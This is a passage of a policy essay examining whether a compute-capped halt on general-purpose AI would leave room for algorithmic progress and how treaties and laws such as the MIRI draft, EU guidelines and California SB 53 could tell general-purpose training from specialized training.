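A cap would slow algorithmic progress if finding good ideas took large training runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and later co-wrote its draft treaty, checked this for 36 innovations that went into pretraining Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the FLOP of every model the researchers had trained for it and work out the combined speed of their chips.

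The amounts of compute were small. All the experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations used practically no compute because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so nobody had to train a model to check that the result was as good. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which splits training across many chips, used a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s.

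Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if researchers could use no more compute than GPT-2's training took, and about half if they could use no more than eight H100s. The MIRI draft's compute limits are looser than both. Its approval threshold is 10^22 FLOP per run, about five times GPT-2's total, and it lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If the draft had relied on compute limits alone, at least half of the innovations would therefore have needed no approval.

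The figures leave out failed experiments and the later, larger runs that showed an idea still worked at scale. They also leave out closed labs, where the biggest experiments happen. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so Barnett expects a cap's true effect on these innovations to be smaller.

However, among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, total compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and the draft's limits would start to matter a great deal.

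Barnett sorted the innovations by type, such as architecture or data, rather than by the field they came from, so the catalog doesn't show how many a halt would have exempted. At least two, the Transformer and byte-pair encoding (a way of splitting text into tokens), came from translation research.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A method that takes little compute to invent may still need a lot of compute to produce large gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from the finding that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding estimates from other papers still left the total below 100-fold.

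Their explanation is that a few innovations help more as developers use more compute. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a gap of several hundred times. By this estimate, the switch to the Transformer and a later correction to how developers divide compute between more parameters and more data account for 88% of the progress the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they tested, such as better optimizers and normalization, together contributed only a factor of 2.6.

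Small experiments would then understate the benefits of the best ideas. Some ideas might look harmful until someone tried them in a large run, so a limit on compute would make them harder to find as well as less useful. Ho raises the objection that this rests on a long extrapolation. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the team projected the results to budgets thousands of times larger.

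Another problem for a halt is that the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 75 times the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that the team took as a typical large budget for 2023. A researcher with an inspector's approval could test ideas well into the range where the Transformer's advantage had become enormous. Only ideas whose benefits first appear above the cap would stay hidden.

Two later measurements found similar rates of progress from small-scale work. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using each year's published recipe and each year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, studied a public contest to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed error rate as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants' records imply a 1.61-fold gain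 a year, although the contest's founder says some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. At 1.6-fold a year, runs at the MIRI cap would match the largest runs of 2025 after about 13 years.

Patel and Han also separated the gains from data and the gains from better models. Over six years, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better networks and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. (The two gains overlap. Together they come to about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.)

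This split matters for exempt work because a protein or weather team has little reason to build a better filter for web text. It might contribute a better network or optimizer, but that kind of progress came to only 1.24-fold a year. Even if every such improvement had come from specialized fields, three years of them would less than double the effective compute of a run at the cap.

That ceiling applies only to small-scale pretraining. Atari, simulated robots and mathematics have contributed most to reinforcement learning and other post-training, where the estimates are much less reliable. Ho's review lists gains of 5-fold to 30-fold for individual post-training methods, and about 10-fold for the first reasoning models. The only yearly rate it lists is an informal threefold estimate from Anthropic, given without explanation.

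### Could small experiments find something much better?

Some critics of Plan A expect a breakthrough, which averages can't rule out. Under the plan, training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while governments try to slow algorithmic progress. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the other measures as more transparency from labs and spreading power across more companies and countries. The planners prefer progress through compute because inspectors can count chips, while nobody can take back a published algorithm. The critic who wanted penalties for sharing new findings thinks researchers will probably find an algorithm that could make AI superhuman even on modest hardware. Another commenter largely agreed with the planners that this is unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

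The critics' best argument is that people learn from far less data than AI models do. Scher and colleagues take this as a sign that much more efficient algorithms exist. They worry more about a sudden jump than about steady progress, which would at least give governments time to notice that a cap was failing. They cite one estimate that the Transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

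The best argument on the other side is that thousands of researchers with strong incentives have looked for such an algorithm without finding it. Ho asks why they have failed if it is easy to find. Ho adds that human feedback and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2, even though someone could have thought of them then.

DeepSeek-V3, sometimes cited as proof that clever methods can replace compute, shows what a good team can save at large scale. It provides very little evidence of what anyone could discover on a few chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that the training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on better chips for a Llama model that performed no better, but the run used more than three times the MIRI cap.

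Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if most progress has depended on growing compute, a fixed cap like MIRI's would hold better than its drafters feared, and the case for also banning research would be weaker. It argues that Plan A would then be harder to make work, because larger runs make good ideas easier to spot. For example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a huge margin with today's compute, so someone would notice it.

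The size of the first effect is uncertain even on Forethought's own evidence. Forethought holds compute at 10^18 FLOP, one-millionth of the MIRI cap, and finds a 155-fold gain, which it converts to a doubling every 13 months. Gundlach spreads the same gain over 11 years, which gives a doubling about every 18 months.

I expect exempt research to produce few methods that greatly improve models under the cap, and more that become valuable when the cap ends.

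Forethought notes that a method that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain with more compute. Ten years of modest-looking results could then produce much larger gains all at once when large training runs resumed.

Plan A has a related problem because its stock of chips keeps growing. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that the burst of AI-driven progress after the deal collapsed would run 25 times faster than it would today if the collapse came in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it came in 2040. One objection, made in a reply, is that some experiments take a fixed amount of time regardless of the number of chips.

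### AI-written software

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-documented case of AI improving AI infrastructure. A user supplies a working program and a way to score it. Gemini models propose changes to the code, the software runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve applies existing general models, rather than a specialized one, to narrow problems, so a halt on training wouldn't affect it.

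One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a 23% speedup of a kernel (a low-level program that runs one operation on a chip) used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup shortens the kernel's own running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training, and even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's machines, which freed 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Live in the Future, a technology site, roughly estimates that this is worth $1 billion to $1.4 billion of hardware. These gains are small compared with ordinary algorithmic progress, which at threefold a year delivers a 1% saving about every three days.

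Results from 2026 are broader. According to Google DeepMind (2026), AlphaEvolve cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. Google's gain was much smaller, probably because Google had already spent years tuning its code. Any company can now use AlphaEvolve this way, since Google began selling it widely in July 2026. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) name chip design among the problems it suits.

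Other teams have had general coding agents write attention kernels. Attention scores every pair of tokens, and storing all the scores in one table is slow. The FlashAttention method avoids this by working through the table in blocks and keeping running totals, as *AVO* (2026) explains. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), groups of Claude agents improved four kernels on Nvidia chips, including attention kernels and one that combines matrix multiplication with communication between chips. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that started from slow but correct code and wrote a 10,200-line attention kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell chips without using the usual libraries. It also cautions that speedups measured on only a few input sizes tend to shrink in real use.

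Faster kernels do the same arithmetic in less time, so they don't allow more training under a FLOP cap. They help people who are short of chips or time, such as someone training on a private cluster of 16 H100s.

### AI-designed chips

Better chips have mattered more than better software. Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 it cost to replicate in 2024. Cheaper computation explains roughly a factor of ten of the drop, using fewer operations explains another factor of three, and faster software explains the remaining factor of about two. Gundlach warns that the underlying prices are uncertain.

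AI already contributes to chip design. AlphaChip, a Google system trained by reinforcement learning, places the blocks of a chip one at a time and is scored on wiring length and crowding once the layout is complete. Google has used it on several generations of its TPU chips, though outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than conventional layout tools. Google has since also used AlphaEvolve on TPU circuits. No published estimate separates AI's share of the improvement in these chips from that of the engineers.

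A halt on general-purpose models would not cover systems like AlphaChip, a chip-layout tool. The MIRI draft restricts how people may use it by banning research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about concealment, because a data center with more efficient chips would draw less power and be easier to hide. A company could still use the same tool to lay out a phone processor, so inspectors would have to examine the chip design, not the software.

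### Where the people and chips would go

A halt would free a lot of researchers and computing power, and most proposals would direct at least some of both toward exempt work. The MIRI draft encourages research on applications such as drug discovery and robotics. IFP's proposal could also shift some researchers and computing power into new applications. In the only real example so far, Anthropic instead moved the staff affected by its six-week delay onto alignment and security.

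The technical staff of the top AI companies is small enough to track. Scher and colleagues put it at around 5,000 people, and say that many people think only hundreds are critical. Their draft would have governments monitor where these staff work, interview them and pay them to do something else. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. The comparison is weak because a language-model researcher who moves to robotics keeps working on the same kinds of network with the same training algorithms, whereas a weapons physicist who moves to medical research stops making bombs easier to build.

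Freed chips would also allow many experiments. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at a third of full speed could finish a run at the 10^24 cap in about eight and a half hours, or roughly 1,000 runs a year. The MIRI draft would require approval for each run, so the number of inspectors could limit research more than the number of chips. A halt that exempted specialized models of any size would not have this approval step.

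No study estimates how all this would affect the rate of progress. The table shows why the effect matters. It uses the threefold annual rate from Ho and colleagues and assumes that exempt research keeps some share of that progress going, measured on a logarithmic scale, so the gain is 3^(share × years).

| Share of normal progress that continues | Gain after 3 years | Gain after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
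| 10% | 1.4 | 3 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 16 |
| 50% | 5.2 | 243 |

A share near the bottom of the table seems most likely at the start of a halt, because so much recent pretraining progress has come from data and scale. It would probably rise as general-model researchers settled into exempt fields and looked for problems that suited what they already knew.

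## How could an agreement tell general-purpose training from specialized training?

A specialized model and a general one can share a network design, a chip cluster and most of their training code. An inspector in the data center would see the same machines during either run, so a halt that treats the two differently needs another way to tell them apart. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have tried four criteria: how much compute the run uses, how broad its data and outputs are, what the developer says the model is for, and what the trained model can do.

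Most of the existing wording comes from disclosure laws, where misclassifying a model affects only paperwork. Under a halt, the same mistake would ban a harmless project or permit a dangerous one. There is also little legal text to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts only eight definitions of "general-purpose AI", against 27 of "generative AI". Most of the definitions describe what a model produces, and few deal with how general it is.

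### Compute

The simplest compute rule was in a US order, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies above either threshold had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

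The order set a lower compute threshold for biology because of concern about biological weapons, which had little to do with generality. It is still a useful precedent for a legal rule that sets different compute limits for different kinds of data. The large versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 were both above the biology threshold and far below the general one.

Compute is also the easiest of the four to check. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can verify it afterward. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate it, one from the hardware and one from the network's architecture, and an inspector can compare the results. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which at full 16-bit speed would be 1.0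 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule-of-thumb estimate from its architecture gives 3.3 × 10^24. Chips often average around a third of full speed, so the two figures are consistent. An architecture estimate of only a thirtieth of the hardware figure would have been a reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

People disagree about which computation to count toward a model's total. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier models, adds any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to the original run. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also counts a large model's training if a small model learns from the large model's outputs. A 10^22 FLOP model with a 10^26 FLOP teacher would count as slightly more than 10^26 under Aguirre's rule, but as 10^22 under the MIRI draft. Aguirre's rule would stop developers from using distillation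 to get around a cap, but taken literally, it would also add all of Gemini's training to a video model's total if Gemini wrote the captions it trained on. Aguirre leaves out trial models that a person looked at and discarded, which Casper and colleagues would include.

A compute limit alone can't separate general models from specialized ones. GPT-3, which could do hundreds of unrelated tasks, took about a seventh of Evo 2's compute. Separate limits for each field help, but then someone has to decide which field a training run belongs to, and a word like "primarily" could let in a lot of data from outside the field. If a halt gave models trained primarily on biological data a higher limit, equal to Evo 2's 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer could fill 49% of the training data with web text and use nearly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP on it. That is more than the MIRI draft allows for a pure language model.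 *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and that seems right here too.

### Broad data and broad outputs

SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The law doesn't define "broad". Evo 2 was trained on genomes from all domains of life, which a biologist would call a broad data set, but it can only output DNA, so it should fail the generality condition.

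The legislators seem to have expected this problem, since they required California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both would matter more for a halt than for a disclosure law. A developer knows its own data, but outsiders rarely see it, so it is hard for them to verify whether a model was trained on a "broad data set."

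The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but it doesn't specify how to measure either. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is presumptively general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or make images or video from text.

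The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. It chose the types of output because it considers language the most versatile type, useful for reasoning as well as for communicating with people. The output condition is much easier to enforce than a rule about data because anyone can check it by using the model.

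The criterion is only a presumption, and it can fail in either direction. The guidelines give examples of models that took 10^24 FLOP to train but are not general-purpose:

| What the model does | Meets the criterion? | Why it isn't general-purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plays chess or video games | No | Generates no language, images or video, and does little else |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | The same |
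| Transcribes speech | Yes | Can only transcribe |
| Reads text aloud | Yes | Can only produce speech from text |
| Sharpens images or fills in missing parts | Yes | Can only do that one job |
| Composes music from text prompts and lyrics | Yes | Can only make music |
| Makes sound effects | Yes | Can only make sounds, and its speech is incoherent |

All of these are exactly at the MIRI draft's cap, so that draft would ban a slightly larger weather model just as it would ban a slightly larger chatbot. The European approach is better at leaving such models alone. But in most of these examples, the compute and outputs wrongly suggest a general-purpose model, so the Commission has to rely on what the model can competently do. The guidelines give no test for that, though they mention that benchmarks might play a part later. A model below 10^23 FLOP also counts as general-purpose if it turns out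 to have general abilities.

Whether the AI Act covers the protein model ESM3 depends largely on the word "language". A passage in the Act's preamble suggests that any model with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on a large amount of data without human labels, is general. ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that the Act's wording leaves room to include it. However, the guidelines require a model to "generate language", which evidently means human language, so the paper concludes that in practice the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. That is a serious gap in a law meant to reduce the risk of biological weapons, but a halt meant to prevent superintelligence should probably leave ESM3 out.

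### When does a modified model count as new?

The Commission also decided that a company modifying another's general model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models in the Act's highest-risk class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

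The Commission expected few modifications in 2025 to reach a third of the original model's training compute. Composer 2 passed that level, since Cursor used about three times the compute that had gone into the base model. But DeepSeek needed at most 16% of V3's training compute to turn V3 into R1. If another company had done the same, the rule would have treated R1 as a minor modification, even though R1 scored twice as high as V3 on a hard mathematics contest. For the largest models of 2025, a third of the original compute would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1,700 times the MIRI draft's limit on further training.

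A different part of the guidelines would be more useful in a halt. When a developer keeps training its own model, the Commission treats everything from the start of the large pretraining run onward as one model. A treaty that counted compute the same way would stop a company from getting around the limit with a series of smaller runs.

The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they show companies how the Commission will enforce it, and since August 2, 2026, enforcement has included fines, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

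### Declared purpose

The MIRI draft allows for specialized AI in its exemptions, list of approved techniques and limits on research, but does not define it.

The carve-outs let the agreement's technical body exempt self-driving cars, medical technology, safety testing and anything else its Director-General considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exemption. An exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and the text sets no upper limit. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an exemption can create a presumption of approval.

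The list of approved techniques applies to every run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors read the training code and check that it uses only methods on the list, which covers network designs, optimizers, ways of preparing data and training algorithms. A new method in the code would also be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. The restriction doesn't apply to prompting and other techniques that don't change the model's parameters.

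This list matters for exempt work. Nearly all the methods that language models borrowed from specialized fields began in runs well below 10^22 FLOP, so the list would not have prevented anyone from inventing them, but it would have kept them out of larger runs until the technical body approved them. However, the draft describes a single list for all fields. If the technical body approved Evo 2's long convolutions so that biologists could train bigger DNA models, language-model developers could also use them in any run under the cap. Separate lists for each field would fix that, though someone would have to maintain them.

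Article VIII of the draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The examples include drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and "robotics for specific tasks".

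An agreement would have trouble telling general-purpose training from specialized training because nobody knows in advance which research will advance general capabilities. The Google team that developed the Transformer, for example, could honestly have called its translation project application-specific.

For doubtful cases, Scher and colleagues propose a special division that researchers could ask for a ruling. It would sort restricted research into work that is forbidden and work that may continue under monitoring. American and Chinese auditors could work inside organizations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Each country would also set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. A translation team that discovered something like the Transformer would be expected to report it through this channel and otherwise keep it secret. But the team would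 first have to recognize the discovery's significance, which would have been hard in 2017.

### Measured ability

Aguirre proposes sorting AI systems by three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can do complex, multi-step tasks with little supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best. Self-driving cars are autonomous but not general, and not necessarily intelligent in this sense. AlphaFold is intelligent but not general. GPT-4 is general but not autonomous, and Aguirre rates it below expert level.

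The requirements grow with the number of properties:

| Properties in which the system is strong | Before training | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) |
| Two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case with guaranteed limits on risk, plus features such as an off switch that nobody can remove |
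| Any number, above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The scheme is designed to permit most specialized AI, since developers need no permission to train a system that is strong in only one way. It is also much looser than the MIRI draft, with a compute limit a thousand times higher. The largest known training runs of 2025 used about half the scheme's limit. Below that limit, the scheme depends almost entirely on the ability test, so the test has to be reliable.

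Aguirre's test for generality gives odd results on some of its own examples. Aguirre counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games, as strongly general. But MuZero learned each game from scratch with a separate network, so its training algorithm is general while the network that plays Go can't play chess. Aguirre counts image generators as not general, yet Veo 3, a closely related video model, can solve mazes and find the edges of objects without special training. A treaty would need to specify that the test applies to the trained model and not the method used to train it.

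Timing is the larger difficulty, because under Aguirre's scheme a developer has to register or get approval before training, and so would have to forecast the model's abilities. That problem led Scher and colleagues to limit compute instead. European law already lets a company use predicted benchmark scores, for instance ones extrapolated from smaller models, to argue that its large model isn't among the most capable. Such forecasts are fairly good for general error rates but much worse for particular skills. Inspectors under the MIRI draft could also demand copies of a partly trained model and test them.

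Test scores also depend on the tester, as the two very different planning scores for the same untrained Qwen model showed. A developer who wanted a model to look narrow could make little effort to bring out its other skills. The revoked American order sensibly counted a model as dangerous if it "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous skills, even if the company had installed safeguards to block them. Under a similar rule, inspectors would try several prompts and a little fine-tuning before deciding that a model couldn't do something.

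### Six systems under four tests

The next table applies one version of each test: the American order's reporting thresholds for compute, the European guidelines for breadth, Article VIII of the MIRI draft for purpose, and Aguirre's three properties for ability. No regulator has ruled on these systems, so the entries are interpretations of each test's wording.

| System | Compute | Breadth | Purpose | Ability |
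| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2, large (DNA) | Must report, under the biology line | Not general | Permitted | Strong in one |
| GraphCast (weather) | No report | Not general | Permitted | Strong in one |
| AlphaProof (Lean) | No report | Probably meets the criterion, since Lean is code, but too narrow | Unclear, since the draft doesn't mention mathematics | Strong in one |
| Nvidia Cosmos (world models) | No report | General, if it makes video from text | Permitted if the developer calls it robotics | Strong in none or one |
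| π0.5 (robots) | No report | Depends on whether the base model's compute counts | Permitted if tidying any home is a "specific task" | Strong in one |
| Composer 2 (coding) | No report | General | Unclear, since better coding speeds up AI research | Probably strong in all three |

The weather model is the only system that all the rules classify correctly. The American order does worst, because it would have required a company to report only Evo 2, which has no visible route to general ability. Composer 2, at roughly 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP including its base model, would have been far below the order's general threshold. Lowering that threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the MIRI cap would stop Evo 2 as well as Composer 2.

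Apart from the biology threshold, the tests give fairly consistent results for Evo 2. If a halt is meant only to prevent superintelligence, models like this one have the strongest case for an exemption above 10^24 FLOP. The danger that someone might use one to design a pathogen is real, but it needs a separate rule, as in the American order.

World models are harder to classify. Under the European criterion, a large text-to-video model counts as general, while Aguirre explicitly classes image generators as narrow. A developer could apply for the self-driving carve-out, and might do so honestly, because simulated streets are useful for training self-driving cars. I would follow the European criterion and keep world models under the general cap, because video is nearly as varied as text.

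The robot model and the Lean prover expose a gap in all four tests, none of which directly checks whether a run starts from random parameters or from an existing general model. AlphaProof and Goedel-Prover-V2 have the same purpose and both output Lean, but only Goedel-Prover-V2 started from a general-purpose language model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) holds that a general model is still general-purpose after someone fine-tunes it for a single prediction task. That is the right default for a halt, because models like Composer 2 and π0.5 inherit so much breadth from their base models. It would put all such work under the limit for further training, whatever the product is called.

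### Can inspectors see past the label?

An obvious objection to any rule about purpose is that developers describe their own models and can mislead without saying anything false. A company that wanted to keep training a general model could describe it in its application as a medical assistant and truthfully name hospitals as the first customers.

Supporters of the MIRI draft can answer that inspectors can check the developer's description by reading the code and all the training data before they approve a run above 10^22 FLOP. The technical body can refuse the run if the developer withholds data. The draft's data center rules also include rerunning declared work to see whether the result matches. Rerunning part of a job would show whether a team had started from random parameters, as it claimed, or from a copy of a general model.

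This is a strong answer when a field has its own kind of data. Evo 2's training data consists almost entirely of four letters, so a short program could flag ordinary English at once. A cheat could write English in DNA letters, but that is expensive. Each character would need four letters, and a typical token has about four characters, so a token of text would take up 16 letters. Hiding as much text as the 120 billion tokens behind DeepSeekMath would take about 1.9 trillion letters, a fifth of everything Evo 2 read. Even if only 1% of the dataset were disguised text, the chance that 500 randomly chosen samples would all miss it is

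0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

Inspectors would still have to recognize disguised text, but English has regular patterns that genomes lack. Protein and weather data would be similarly easy to check.

Inspecting training data works much less well for medicine, law or programming, where the specialist data is ordinary language. A medical model needs textbooks, case notes and journal articles, and it probably needs general text to understand a patient's question. Inspectors could read every document and find nothing suspicious. Robots raise the same problem, since removing web data made π0.5 worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. In these fields, the developer and the inspectors could agree completely about what a model learned from and still disagree about whether it is general.

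Inspection also has practical drawbacks. Inspectors from a rival country would see trade secrets and medical records, so the draft requires their access to be logged and forbids them to take storage devices out of the building. Either the American or the Chinese inspector can withhold approval, so a dispute over whether a model is really medical could turn into a dispute between governments. Nobody would inspect runs below 10^22 FLOP.

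Putting the burden of proof on the developer would help with the harder fields. The European Commission already does this when a company claims that its very large model isn't among the most capable. The company has to supply the evidence, and the rules for the most capable models apply unless the Commission accepts it. A company that wins an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission also refuses to count safety measures as a reason for an exemption. A medical carve-out could work the same way. The developer would test the model on subjects unrelated to medicine before and during training, and inspectors would repeat some of the tests. If the model kept improving at programming or long computer tasks, the exemption would end and the ordinary compute limits would apply.
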